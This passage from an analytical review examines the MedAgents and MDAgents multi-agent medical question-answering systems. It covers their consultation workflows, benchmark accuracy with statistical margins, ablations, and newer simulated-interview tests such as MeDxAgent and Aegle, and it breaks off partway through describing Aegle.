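The prompt for the option experts also includes a warning that some options may look right at first but turn out to be misleading. This is the closest the MedAgents prompts come to an instruction against anchoring. A single model could receive the same warning, so any benefit from it would be little evidence about the effect of using a team.

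### One report and several rounds of votes

Another call to the model, in the role of a medical assistant, condenses all the analyses into a report with two headings, "Key Knowledge" and "Total Analysis". The experts then vote on this report. Each one receives the text and a reminder of its specialty, and has to answer only yes or no to whether its opinions are consistent with the report. An expert that votes no also proposes a change. In plain pseudocode, the loop runs like this:

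```
report     = summary of all the analyses
objections = empty list
round      = 0
agreed     = no

while agreed is no and round is less than 5:
    round  = round + 1
    agreed = yes
    for each expert:
        the expert reads the report and votes YES or NO
        if the vote is NO:
            agreed = no
            add the expert's proposed change to objections
    if agreed is no:
        report = report rewritten in the light of objections

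send the report to the decision-maker
```

The loop stops when every expert votes yes or after five rounds. If an expert still objects in the fifth round, the model rewrites the report once more, and the experts don't vote on the new version. Tang and colleagues still call this version the unanimous report.

With seven experts voting, a question takes at least 18 model calls, and 86 if all seven object in every round. In practice the discussions seem to be short. Kim, Park and colleagues measured an average of 20.3 calls when they ran MedAgents with five agents, and Tang and colleagues report about 40 seconds and 1.4 US cents per question.

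The first report on the infant's case ruled out three of the four options, including the 22q11 deletion, which left retinoic acid. Experts objected, and the final report named the 22q11 deletion as one of the most common genetic abnormalities behind such heart defects. The consultation therefore corrected a mistake, but the system may have introduced that mistake itself, because the quoted fragments from the option experts do not reject the 22q11 deletion. If the mistake first appeared in the summary, a single model answering directly would not have needed the correction.

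Requiring everyone to agree gives a minority more power than a majority vote does. In another published example, a 23-year-old student has monthly attacks of chest discomfort, shaking and sweating and has become afraid to leave home. The question is which drug suits long-term treatment. The first report recommended citalopram, an antidepressant, along with propranolol, which slows the heart. Three of the five experts, including the psychiatry expert, approved it. The cardiology and neurology experts voted no, and the next report recommended citalopram alone, which is the right answer.

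The embryo question went much the same way. Three of five experts, including the embryology expert, approved a report that listed two membranes as sources. After the dermatology and endocrinology experts objected, the revised report gave the correct one as the main source.

A majority vote would have kept the first report both times, so MedAgents does better than a vote-counting system on the fifth premise, the recognition of a correct minority. But Tang and colleagues picked these examples to show the system correcting itself, so we can't tell from them how often a mistaken objection spoils a good report. The rewriting prompt includes the expert's advice and an instruction to revise the analysis based on it, but no instruction to check whether the advice is sound. Oddly, the expert with the most relevant title approved the weaker report in both cases. Perhaps outsiders notice what insiders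 miss, as the designers of such teams hope. It's equally possible that the titles add little knowledge and that chance decided who objected.

The votes are less independent than the separate analyses. No expert sees the other votes in the same round, but all of them judge a summary that already merges everyone's views. They start from its conclusion, much as the night doctor in the tuberculosis case started from the words "heart failure" in the handover. In the paper's formulas, a voter receives neither the exam question nor its own earlier analysis, so if the summary left out a patient's weight loss, no voter could put it back.

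The report is a shared record of a sort, but its headings don't separate findings from hypotheses. Under "Key Knowledge", the first report on the infant includes "symptoms suggesting VSD" (ventricular septal defect). A record of findings would have listed the murmur, cough and poor feeding there and left the diagnosis for later. An expert who suspected something else would have to argue against a diagnosis already listed as knowledge.

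In the fifth and last stage, a decision-maker receives the question, the options and the final report, and answers with a single letter. The question includes the patient's details, so the decision-maker could in principle catch something the report left out. It doesn't receive the votes, the objections or the separate analyses, so a minority view reaches it only if the report includes that view. The prompt also states that the analyses should lead to the correct response, which gives the decision-maker little encouragement to overrule the report.

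### Rating the case in MDAgents

MDAgents adds a step before any team meets, in which a moderator agent, acting as a general practitioner or emergency doctor, rates the question's complexity. The rating determines how the system handles the question. A question is low complexity if a primary care doctor could answer it without relying much on specialists, moderate if that doctor would need to consult a team of specialists, and high if it requires specialists from several departments.

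| Rating | Who works on the case | Basis of the final answer | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One primary care agent, with three worked examples in its prompt | That agent's own answer | 14.7 seconds |
| Moderate | A multidisciplinary team that discusses the case | The record of the conversation | 95.5 seconds |
| High | A sequence of teams, called an integrated care team | The teams' written reports | 226 seconds |

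Kim, Park and colleagues argue that a team of specialists is excessive for an obvious question and that a single generalist may be inadequate for a hard one. With three agents, MDAgents averaged 9.3 model calls per question, less than half as many as MedAgents.

A low complexity rating can leave bias uncorrected because it sends the question to one agent, and no other agent checks the answer. The premises about separate views and a good aggregator don't apply, and the agent can commit too early to a diagnosis, which is the error a team is supposed to correct. The rating is also a first impression. A case that looks simple because its opening lines carry a familiar label is both more likely to go to a lone agent and more likely to mislead it. With the woman who had tuberculosis, much would have depended on how the moderator weighed two months of worsening breathlessness against the words "heart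 failure".

There is little evidence that models rate complexity well. Kim, Park and colleagues had three physicians and four models rate 50 MedQA questions as low, moderate or high. The physicians hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement score was 0.27, where 1 would be perfect, with a margin of error from −0.14 to 0.55, which includes zero. Each model's ratings had almost no correlation with the physicians' majority view (−0.09 to 0.11). Since the physicians themselves disagreed, this doesn't prove that the models were wrong, but it does mean that the ratings have no firm medical standard behind them.

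Kim, Park and colleagues also tested whether the chosen level worked. They ran 25 MedQA questions ten times at each of the three levels and estimated that the model picked the level with the best success rate about 81% of the time. This is more encouraging, but 25 questions is a small sample, and an easy question answered correctly at all three levels has no single best level. The researchers also describe MedQA, PubMedQA and DDXPlus as low in complexity, largely because of their format, whereas the model rated 64% of the text-only questions as high in complexity.

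The question about the infant could plausibly get any of the three ratings. A doctor who remembers which defects go with which deletions can answer it alone, while one who doesn't would want a cardiologist and a geneticist. If it were rated low, one agent would answer it and the process would end.

### Recruiting and discussing a moderate case

When a case is rated moderate, a recruiter agent chooses experts, up to a set number, and states how they relate to one another. Kim, Park and colleagues publish two walk-throughs of other cases, but the sample line in their recruiter prompt would suit the infant's case well. It lists a pulmonologist, a neonatologist, a medical geneticist and a pediatrician as equals, and apparently ranks all four above a cardiologist.

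Ranking agents may make them less independent. An agent told its place in a hierarchy could defer to those above it, as the junior residents did in the tuberculosis case. If the recruiter misjudges which specialty matters, it may place the best-informed agent at the bottom, which in the infant's case might well be the cardiologist.

After an initial assessment, the discussion proceeds in rounds:

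1. Each agent reads the opinions of the others and states whether it wants to talk to anyone, and to whom.
2. The agents exchange messages for a fixed number of turns.
3. The program compares the agents' opinions. If they match, the discussion ends.
4. If they differ, the moderator reads the conversation and writes feedback for each agent. A new round then begins, and the agents can still read the earlier conversation.

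The discussion also ends when it reaches the maximum number of rounds or when the agents do not agree to continue, so it can stop before they resolve their disagreement. In the earlier version of the paper, Kim, Park and colleagues checked for agreement by hand. The program later did this automatically.

Suppose the pediatrician and the geneticist choose the 22q11 deletion and the cardiologist chooses the deletion on chromosome 7. The cardiologist's mistake is understandable, because that deletion also causes heart problems, typically a narrowing just above the aortic valve. After reading the exchange, the moderator might tell the cardiologist that such a narrowing would produce a different murmur, and ask the others to explain why the absence of blueness fits their answer. In the next round, the cardiologist could change its answer for a good reason, because it had learned of a fact it had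 overlooked.

Feedback of this kind would support the argument for teams, because it sends the agents back to the evidence. But it can also spread an error. If a moderator that leans toward chromosome 7 gives feedback to every agent, the team's errors become more alike. The published prompts don't include one for the feedback, so readers can't tell whether the moderator is instructed to re-examine the findings or to bring the agents to agreement. The wording of such instructions can decide the outcome, as it did in Bai and colleagues' simulated surgery department.

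The MDAgents discussion prompt instructs each agent to deliver its opinion "in a way to convince other expert with a short reason". But every agent works from the same exam question, so none has a new finding with which to persuade the others. The agents could hold truly separate views only in the initial assessment, provided that they write it without seeing one another's answers. After that, they lose their independence sooner and more completely than the agents in MedAgents, where each question expert finishes a full analysis before any merging starts.

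Kim, Park and colleagues track the discussion with a measure called entropy, which is zero when all agents give the same answer and rises as their answers spread out. For M different answers, where p(x) is the share of agents that give answer x, it is

H = −[p(x₁) log₂ p(x₁) + … + p(x_M) log₂ p(x_M)]

Five agents split three to two have an entropy of 0.97. Entropy fell over the rounds for text, image and video questions, which Kim, Park and colleagues treat as a strength of the system. But entropy depends only on how far the agents agree, so it also falls to zero when all five settle on the wrong diagnosis.

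### Teams in sequence

Cases rated high go to an initial assessment team, then to diagnostic teams, and finally to a review and decision team. Each team has a lead clinician and writes a report. Kim, Park and colleagues present it as an advantage that each team builds on the previous team's work.

This arrangement resembles the handovers that went wrong in the tuberculosis case. If the initial assessment team wrote that the infant had a lung infection, the diagnostic teams would begin from that label. In the paper's pseudocode, however, each team receives only the question and doesn't appear to read the earlier reports. This contradicts the paper's description, and the difference matters a great deal for anchoring.

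One of the developers' own comparisons suggests that working in sequence lowers accuracy. On high-complexity questions with images, agents that didn't discuss their answers were right 39% of the time when they worked in sequence and 56% of the time when they worked in parallel. Discussion added six points to the sequential result and three to the parallel one. Working in parallel therefore made a much bigger difference than discussion, although Kim, Park and colleagues emphasise the value of discussion when they interpret these figures. The result fits the premise that agents should form their views separately, but the comparison measured only accuracy, because the questions had no planted cue.

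### The final answer in MDAgents

A decision-maker reviews the material from the earlier steps and gives the answer. For a moderate case, the MDAgents decision-maker reads the whole conversation, including the arguments that persuaded no one, while the MedAgents decision-maker sees only the polished report. If a geneticist alone favoured the 22q11 deletion, that opinion would remain in the MDAgents log. But the decision-maker is then prompted to decide by a stated method, such as majority voting, under which the geneticist would still be outvoted.

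The conversation log and the team reports both mix findings with hypotheses. The log records the murmur, the agents' interpretations of it and the moderator's comments in the order they arose. For a high-complexity case, the agents' instructions to extract "key knowledge" and write a combined analysis are worded almost the same as the MedAgents prompt.

The paper is also inconsistent about who makes the final decision. The text describes a separate decision-maker, but in a pseudocode comment the moderator decides moderate cases. If the pseudocode is accurate, the moderator rates the infant's case, comments on every agent's reasoning and then picks the answer, so a wrong first impression could affect all three steps.

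## The developers' benchmark results

Tang and colleagues tested MedAgents in 2023, and Kim, Park and colleagues tested MDAgents in 2024. The tests mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken. Both groups measured accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly, so their results can support the claim that a team scores higher but are weak evidence on whether it is less biased.

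### MedAgents against a single model

Tang and colleagues ran MedAgents on nine question sets: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and six medical or biological subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. They report drawing 300 random questions from each set. For comparison, they gave the same questions to the same model without a team, either with only the question (zero-shot) or with several worked examples as well (few-shot). MedAgents had no worked examples.

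| Accuracy (%) | GPT-3.5, MedQA | GPT-3.5, average of nine sets | GPT-4, MedQA | GPT-4, average of nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct answer | 54.3 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought with self-consistency | 61.3 | 70.9 | 74.5 | 83.0 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought with self-consistency | 62.1 | 71.6 | 82.9 | 85.4 |
| MedAgents | 64.1 | 72.1 | 83.7 | 86.7 |

With GPT-4, MedAgents beat zero-shot self-consistency by 9.2 points on MedQA and by 3.7 points on average. Its lead over a single model given worked examples was only 0.8 points on MedQA and 1.3 on average, so adding a few examples to the prompt helped GPT-4 almost as much as the multi-agent consultation did. MedAgents beat this stronger baseline on eight of the nine datasets, which would happen only about 2% of the time if each dataset were a coin toss, so its small lead is probably real.

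Results with GPT-3.5 were more mixed. MedAgents had the highest average score, but zero-shot self-consistency scored higher on PubMedQA (75.7% against 72.9%) and on anatomy (71.1% against 65.2%).

The comparison also gives MedAgents more computation. A full consultation takes at least 18 model calls, while self-consistency used five answers, so some of the 9.2 points may come from the extra calls rather than the specialists.

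The single-model scores are unstable. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step, without examples, lowered its MedQA score from 73.0% to 61.8%, which Tang and colleagues attribute to invented medical facts in the written reasoning. When they included worked examples, step-by-step reasoning still lowered the score, from 76.6% to 73.3%. Kim, Park and colleagues made the same comparison with worked examples and found that step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score from 72.9% to 82.5%. These opposite results suggest that a team's lead over a single model depends a good deal on how well its developers set up the single model.

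### MDAgents on ten question sets

Kim, Park and colleagues used 50 questions from each of ten sets and ran every method with three random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. They compared MDAgents with six single-agent methods and eight group methods, including MedAgents. For the video questions, they used Google's Gemini-Pro instead of GPT-4.

| Question set | Material | MDAgents | Best single-agent method | Best group method |
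|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US licensing exam | 88.7 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 75.0 | 63.1 | 79.7 |
| Path-VQA | Pathology images | 65.3 | 61.4 | 62.1 |
| PMC-VQA | Images from journal articles | 56.4 | 53.4 | 42.6 |
| MedVidQA | Instructional videos | 56.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| DDXPlus | Computer-generated patients | 77.9 | 72.7 | 68.4 |
| SymCat | Computer-generated symptom records | 93.1 | 88.7 | 91.9 |
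| JAMA Clinical Challenge | Difficult real cases | 70.9 | 71.0 | 70.0 |
| MedBullets | Exam-style cases | 80.8 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 55.9 | 53.4 | 53.5 |

MDAgents was best on seven of the ten sets. On MedQA it scored 88.7%, against 83.9% for few-shot self-consistency and 79.1% for MedAgents. Kim, Park and colleagues ran MedAgents themselves, and their result was 4.6 points below the 83.7% that Tang and colleagues had reported. One reason may be that Kim, Park and colleagues describe their MedQA questions as having five options, while Tang and colleagues used four. With only 50 questions, chance could also explain the difference.

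The other group methods did much worse than MDAgents. The best single-agent method beat the best of them on MedQA, PMC-VQA, DDXPlus and JAMA Clinical Challenge. Of all the sets, the last two most directly ask for a diagnosis from a difficult or incomplete picture. On the hard real cases of JAMA Clinical Challenge, a single agent narrowly beat every group, including MDAgents, although Kim, Park and colleagues conclude that single agents excel at straightforward tasks and groups at complex ones. Groups had their largest advantage on PubMedQA, which has no patient cases.

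In an appendix, Kim, Park and colleagues also report a larger test on all 1,273 MedQA questions, using the cheaper model GPT-4o mini. MDAgents scored 83.6%, compared with 77.2% for self-consistency and 80.2% for Reconcile, a method in which agents discuss a question and then vote. This is the best evidence in either paper that a multi-agent system scores higher than a single model, because it doesn't depend on a small sample.

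### How large a gap chance can produce

A benchmark score is an estimate, because another equally suitable set of exam questions would have given a slightly different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the uncertainty. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For MedAgents with GPT-4 on MedQA, this is √(0.837 × 0.163 / 300) = 0.021, which gives a margin of 4.2 points. For MDAgents it is √(0.887 × 0.113 / 50) = 0.045, a margin of 8.8 points. The true accuracy of MDAgents on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 97%.

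The gap between two systems' scores has its own margin of error. If the systems answered different questions, Miller's method calculates the standard error of the gap by squaring both standard errors, adding them and taking the square root. If they answered the same questions, the margin is usually smaller, because both systems tend to fail on the hard questions and part of the error cancels. Calculating it exactly requires the result for every question, which neither paper reports. Wang (2025) offers a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the standard error of the gap on the same questions is about as large as that of one score.

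The table applies both methods to the main MedQA results. For the same-question margin, p is the midpoint of the two scores.

| Comparison on MedQA | Questions | Gap (points) | Margin, same questions | Margin, different questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgents and zero-shot self-consistency, GPT-4 | 300 | 9.2 | ±4.6 | ±6.5 |
| MedAgents and few-shot self-consistency, GPT-4 | 300 | 0.8 | ±4.2 | ±6.0 |
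| MDAgents and few-shot self-consistency, GPT-4 | 50 | 4.8 | ±9.5 | ±13.4 |
| MDAgents and MedAgents, GPT-4 | 50 | 9.6 | ±10.2 | ±14.3 |
| MDAgents and self-consistency, GPT-4o mini | 1,273 | 6.4 | ±2.2 | ±3.1 |

MedAgents clearly beat zero-shot self-consistency, but its 0.8-point lead over few-shot self-consistency was only two or three questions. The headline lead of MDAgents over self-consistency was also two or three questions, out of 50, about half its margin of error. On the full question set, the lead was about three times its margin of error.

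Using three seeds makes the 50-question results somewhat more reliable. Repeating a test averages out the variation in a model's answers, but as Miller and Wang both explain, it can't remove the error from the choice of questions. At best, if all the error averaged out or each seed drew a fresh set of 50 questions, the margins of error would shrink by a factor of √3. The 4.8-point gap would still be within its 5.5-point margin, while the 9.6-point gap between MDAgents and MedAgents would exceed its 5.9-point margin.

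The two papers' evidence of stability mostly reflects variation between runs. Tang and colleagues repeated their test five times on 300 questions and got an average of 83.5% for GPT-4, against 83.7% in a single run. This suggests that randomness in the agents' wording has little effect on the score, but a second sample of 300 questions could have moved it by several points. Kim, Park and colleagues report 88.7% ± 4.0, and that range also comes from variation between their three seeds.

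The sample size stated in the MedAgents paper is also doubtful. Any score on 300 questions is a multiple of one third of a percentage point, so 74.5% and 82.9% are not possible. The six MMLU subjects together contain 1,089 questions, too few to supply 300 each. Some of the scores probably come from a different number of questions, perhaps a larger one, so the margins for MedAgents are approximate.

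With GPT-4, MDAgents came first among 15 methods on seven of ten test sets, which is stronger evidence in its favor than its lead on any single set. If all 15 methods were equally good, each would come first on any one set about one time in 15 and would be extremely unlikely to win seven of the ten. MDAgents therefore almost certainly had some general advantage over the alternatives with GPT-4.

### Results with other models

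That advantage did not carry over well to other models. The appendix to the MDAgents paper includes results for GPT-3.5 on the six text-only sets, where MDAgents was best only on MedQA, with 64.0%. On MedBullets it scored 55.3%, against 63.0% for self-consistency.

With Gemini-Pro, MDAgents scored highest on four of the ten sets, but it trailed the best single-agent method on all five sets that Kim, Park and colleagues classify as clinical reasoning and diagnosis. On DDXPlus it scored 59.2%, against 65.5% for chain-of-thought with examples. On SymCat it scored 65.0%, while a single agent scored 92.5% with an elaborate prompt and 88.9% with a plain zero-shot question. A gap of more than 20 points is too large to be chance, even with 50 questions. The team procedure seems to have turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

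A rerun with 100 questions per set, mostly on GPT-4o mini, also changed some of the rankings. MDAgents kept its lead on MedQA, with 87% against 83% for the next best method. It lost its lead on pathology images, with 60% against 64% for a weighted vote, and took first place on PubMedQA by a single question. Because some rankings changed with the model and the sample, these results are a poor basis for choosing a system for a particular hospital task.

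Single models have since outscored both teams on MedQA. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), GPT-5 alone scored 95.84%. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the best of fourteen models scored 94.7%, and ten, including the small Qwen 3.5 9B, beat a 2023 reference score of 86.1% for GPT-4. That reference score is higher than both the 83.7% of MedAgents on GPT-4 and the 73.0% that Tang and colleagues measured for GPT-4 with a plain prompt, probably because of differences in prompting or in the version of GPT-4.

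These newer scores leave a team at most five or six points to gain on MedQA. The best PubMedQA score has barely moved, from 81.2% in 2023 to 81.6%. One way to leave more room for improvement is to keep only hard questions. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) selects questions that fewer than half of the tested models answered correctly, which cuts GPT-4o's MedQA score from 88.2% to 32.2%. Later comparisons of teams with single models use such sets.

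### What each stage of MedAgents contributes

Tang and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much they contribute. On MedQA, accuracy rose as they put the stages back one at a time:

| Version | Accuracy on MedQA | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 49% | |
| Chain-of-thought | 55% | +6 |
| Separate expert analyses | 62% | +7 |
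| Analyses and summary report | 65% | +3 |
| Analyses, summary and consultation | 67% | +2 |

More than half of the 12-point gain over chain-of-thought came from the experts' separate analyses, before any voting. This fits the evidence from physicians, whose pooled opinions improved without any discussion. The rounds of voting and rewriting, the most elaborate part of MedAgents, added two points.

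However, the paper does not name the model or the number of questions for this test, and the results match neither the 64.1% that MedAgents scored with GPT-3.5 nor the 83.7% with GPT-4. All five scores are whole numbers, which would fit a sample of 100 questions. If so, the last two steps amount to only three and two questions, differences that chance could easily produce. Even the seven points from the separate analyses may not reflect the specialist roles, because the ablation did not test several agents writing analyses without assigned specialties.

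Tang and colleagues also tried several numbers of experts for each question set and kept the one that scored best. They don't mention using separate questions to make this choice. If they used the test questions, the final scores are slightly too high, because the number that scored best did so partly by luck.

The MedAgents paper also reports results with individual experts removed from the team. With GPT-3.5 on MedQA, the full team scored 63.8%, compared with 60.5% without the expert most relevant to the question and 66.2% without the least relevant one. The pattern was the same on MedMCQA, where removing the least relevant expert raised the score from 58.9% to 61.5%. Taken at face value, these results undermine the idea that every additional perspective is useful, since the least relevant expert lowered accuracy on average. They also conflict with the published example in which a dermatology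 expert and an endocrinology expert corrected the report on the embryo's fluid.

This test used only 20 questions because people had to judge the experts' relevance by hand. Each question is worth five percentage points, so a gain of 2.4 points is less than one question. None of these scores is possible on 20 questions unless each is an average of several runs. Tang and colleagues treat the differences as minor, and the test is too small to support a firm conclusion about which specialists to invite.

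### Different specialties against identical ones

One experiment in the MedAgents paper comes close to testing whether the variety of specialist roles matters. Tang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and 300 questions to compare a team of six different specialties with teams whose agents all had the same specialty.

| Team | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Six different specialties | 64.1% | 59.3% |
| Six identical specialties | 59.2% | 58.1% |
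| Five identical specialties | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Four identical specialties | 55.9% | 57.0% |

This comparison comes closest in either paper to testing the specialist-role claim, because only the mixture of specialties changes, while the model, the workflow and the stated number of agents stay the same. The other comparisons change several things at once. MedAgents beats self-consistency, for example, but the two differ in roles, discussion, summary and number of calls. Kim, Park and colleagues varied the number of agents, the complexity level, the moderator and the access to outside knowledge, but they never ran MDAgents without its specialist titles.

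The developers did include DyLAN, a method whose four agents have no particular roles, and it scored 64.2% on MedQA with GPT-4. This result can't replace the missing test of specialist roles, because DyLAN's discussion procedure is also different. DyLAN scored about 11 points below GPT-4 answering a plain question, so something other than the lack of specialties probably lowered its score.

In the MedAgents experiment, using different specialties gained 4.9 points on MedQA and 1.2 on MedMCQA. The same-question margins of error are ±5.5 and ±5.6 points, so either gain could be due to chance. Both gains are in the direction designers would predict. The gain may be larger on MedQA because its patient descriptions give different specialists more to disagree about than MedMCQA's factual questions do. But this is a guess, and the smaller gain on MedMCQA is equally compatible with no effect.

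The team sizes may not match either. The scores for six different specialties are identical to the headline GPT-3.5 scores, which came from seven experts according to the paper's settings. Perhaps two of the seven shared a specialty, as happened with cardiology in the infant's case. If the comparison was between seven agents and six, part of the gap comes from the extra agent, since removing each identical agent lowered the MedQA score by about 1.7 points.

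Even a solid result wouldn't show whether a varied team of specialists does better than a team with no specialties. The experiment compares the varied team with six identical specialists, such as six cardiologists, and an unsuitable specialty could make those six worse than six agents with no specialty. On MedQA, the identical specialists scored 59.2%, below the 61.3% that GPT-3.5 reached through self-consistency with no roles. The experiment also includes no misleading cue, so it can't show whether variety makes a team harder to mislead.

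### What drives the MDAgents score

Kim, Park and colleagues attribute much of their system's success to matching the size of the team to the question. To test this, they assigned all questions to the same complexity level, trying each of the three levels in turn. On text-only questions, the adaptive system scored 81.2%, compared with 64.2% when one primary care agent answered everything, 71.6% when one multidisciplinary team did, and 65.8% when a sequence of teams did.

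A single team beat a single agent by 7.4 points, but the most elaborate arrangement beat the single agent by only 1.6 points, so adding specialists did not reliably help. Choosing the procedure for each question accounts for the other ten points or so.

The size of that effect is surprising, given how poorly the models' complexity ratings agreed with physicians' ratings. The models rated 64% of text-only questions high in complexity. If the sequence of teams had been right on 65.8% of these, the same as its accuracy on all questions, the system could have scored at most 0.64 × 65.8 + 36 = 78.1%, even with every other answer correct. The reported score was 81.2%, so either the moderator sent the sequence of teams questions on which it did unusually well, or the adaptive and fixed versions differed in some other way. A test on new questions would help to decide between these explanations.

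The MDAgents score also only partly measures team performance, because the system chooses between a single agent and a team for each question. The moderator rated 55% of the questions with images and 87% of those with video as low in complexity, so a single agent answered them. On the video questions, MDAgents was mostly one model with three worked examples in its prompt.

Accuracy in MDAgents peaked at 83.5% with three agents, which Kim, Park and colleagues present as a sign of efficiency. The peak also fits the view that the agents make overlapping mistakes, since a majority vote of independent voters would keep getting more accurate as more were added. The identical specialists in MedAgents did slightly better as their number rose from four to six, but the gains were within the margin of error.

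MDAgents makes far fewer model calls than MedAgents, but its 9.3 calls per question are still about 50% more than the 6.0 that self-consistency makes, so the comparison between MDAgents and self-consistency was not on equal terms. Kim, Park and colleagues estimate that running MDAgents with GPT-4 on every MedQA question would cost $172 (about 14 cents per question), compared with $55 (about 4 cents per question) for one chain-of-thought answer to each.

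The largest improvement came from adding both retrieval and the moderator's review of the discussion. In retrieval, a program searches medical texts and adds relevant passages to the agents' prompts.

| Version of MDAgents | Average accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Without either addition | 71.8% | |
| With retrieval | 75.2% | 3.4 |
| With the moderator's review | 77.6% | 5.8 |
| With both | 80.3% | 8.5 |

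The paper's abstract reports a combined gain of 11.8%, which is the relative increase from 71.8 to 80.3. The absolute gain is 8.5 percentage points. Separately, the two additions gain 3.4 and 5.8 points, so their combined gain is slightly less than the 9.2-point sum, although Kim, Park and colleagues call the effect synergistic.

The starting figure of 71.8% is almost the same as the average of the ten headline scores, 72.0%. The headline results therefore seem to come from a version without the moderator's review, although the review is part of the published design. The 80.3% figure is probably a better measure of what the full system can do, but Kim, Park and colleagues did not add retrieval to the single-agent methods. A single model given the same passages might have gained as much.

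Kim, Park and colleagues tested retrieval partly to find out whether assigning a role is enough to make an agent perform like an expert. Giving the agents retrieved medical knowledge at the start raised the average to 76.0%, 4.2 points above role assignment alone. Assigning a specialist role does not give a model knowledge it lacks. Tang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining 40 wrong answers from MedQA and MedMCQA. In 77% of them, MedAgents either lacked the relevant knowledge or applied the wrong knowledge.

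### Whether either paper measures bias

Neither paper measures anchoring, premature closure or any other named cognitive bias, in its main text or appendices. MedAgents mentions bias only in its ethics statement, as a possible risk of using language models in medicine. Its analysis of wrong answers has four categories: missing knowledge, misapplied knowledge, inconsistency and faulty reasoning. If an expert agent had fixed on the first symptom in a question and ignored the rest, the error would have fallen into one of these categories, and the analysis would not have recorded its cause.

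Kim, Park and colleagues found that MDAgents performed better when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. To explain this, they cite research suggesting that creative approaches to diagnosis can reduce cognitive bias in clinicians. But their experiment measured only accuracy, at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.2. More varied answers could raise accuracy for other reasons, such as giving the team more chances to hit on a correct option.

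Higher scores on exam questions may partly reflect resistance to misleading details, since question writers choose wrong options that look plausible. MedAgents' warning about misleading options may help here. But better recall of medical facts could also raise the scores, and neither group added misleading cues to its questions to separate the two effects.

Kim, Park and colleagues measured entropy during MDAgents discussions on 30 questions from each set and found that it fell. This is the result most easily mistaken for a reduction in bias. It would suggest less bias only if the agents moved toward the right answer more often than away from it, and the paper does not report how often the majority was right before and after discussion.

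There is some reason for doubt because that experiment used Gemini-Pro, and MDAgents scored lower than a single agent on all five diagnostic sets when it used this model.

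## Tests on clinical cases and simulated interviews

MedAgents and MDAgents were tested mostly on questions that supply every finding at once. A system that has settled on heart failure can misread such a question, but a finding such as weight loss is still included and may change its answer. In a clinic, someone has to ask about weight loss first. Several newer tests therefore use simulated interviews.

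### Why asking gives anchoring more room

In an exam question, an early hypothesis can only distort how a system weighs the findings. In an interview, it also affects which findings the system obtains. Suppose a case turns on one fact, such as the infliximab in the tuberculosis case, and a system names the right disease 80% of the time when it knows the fact and 20% of the time when it doesn't. An exam question always includes the fact, so the system scores 80%. In an interview, the score depends on q, the probability that the system asks the right question:

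accuracy = 0.8 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6 × q

An interviewer that asks about medicines 70% of the time scores 62%. If an early suspicion of heart disease lowers that rate to 30%, the score falls to 38%, even though the system interprets the evidence as well as before.

*MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 4,421 cases in 20 specialties, drawn from exam questions, written vignettes and published case reports. The model diagnosed 66.8% of them correctly when it received the whole case, but only 47.1% when it had to interview a simulated patient and could ask at most 20 questions.

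They also varied when the questioning agent began to see the system's own leading diagnoses, along with the same instruction to ask whatever would best separate them. Accuracy was 52.8% when this began at the tenth question, 50.4% at the fifth and 34.7% at the second, when the system knew little more than the main complaint, age and sex. Sanghvi and colleagues attribute the loss to anchoring on weak hypotheses. Part of the loss may have come from narrow questions about details that the case didn't contain, which left the system with less evidence. The patient answered "I don't know" to 69% of questions with the early start, against 60% with the late one. The experiment involved one questioning agent, so it can't show whether a team would resist the effect.

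The 2026 review *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* reports that models that answer 84% to 90% of exam questions correctly often succeed on only 45% to 69% of tests that imitate practice. These tests differ from exams in many ways besides requiring models to ask for findings.

### What a simulated patient can answer

When a system asks a simulator for a finding that the case doesn't contain, the simulator's reply can influence the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO and the interview test built for it. At first, the simulator replied that such results were not available. Because this reply revealed which lines of questioning were unproductive, Nori and colleagues had a language model write plausible results instead. That model can see the final diagnosis,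 which Sanghvi and colleagues criticise as a possible leak. Physicians reviewed 508 of the replies and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

*STAGE-Med* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, using cases from the records of a Boston hospital. When a system requests a test that the hospital's doctors did not order on the first day, the simulator replies that nobody performed it. This avoids invented results, but it also limits the system to the evidence the original doctors chose to collect. For example, a team that suspected tuberculosis when those doctors did not could request the right test and get no result.

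| System | Cases | Model in the main test | Reply when the case lacks the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegle | 1,500 records from Chinese hospitals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | The patient is not sure |
| MAI-DxO | 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | o3 | A model writes a plausible result |
| MeDxAgent | 4,421 exam questions, vignettes and case reports | GPT-4o | "I don't know" |
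| STAGE-Med | 500 records from a Boston hospital | Qwen2.5-72B | Nobody performed the test |

Accuracy figures from different rows are therefore not comparable, and the useful comparisons are between systems in the same test.

### How Aegle takes a history

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues released Aegle, which they designed for first outpatient visits. All its agents share a record laid out as a SOAP clinical note, with findings in five fields: basic information, history of the present illness, past medical history, physical examination and test results.

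In the first stage, Aegle only collects findings. Each round runs like this:

1. An agent called the orchestrator reads the conversation and the record, and decides which specialists to activate. If only a simple detail is missing, it can write the next question itself.
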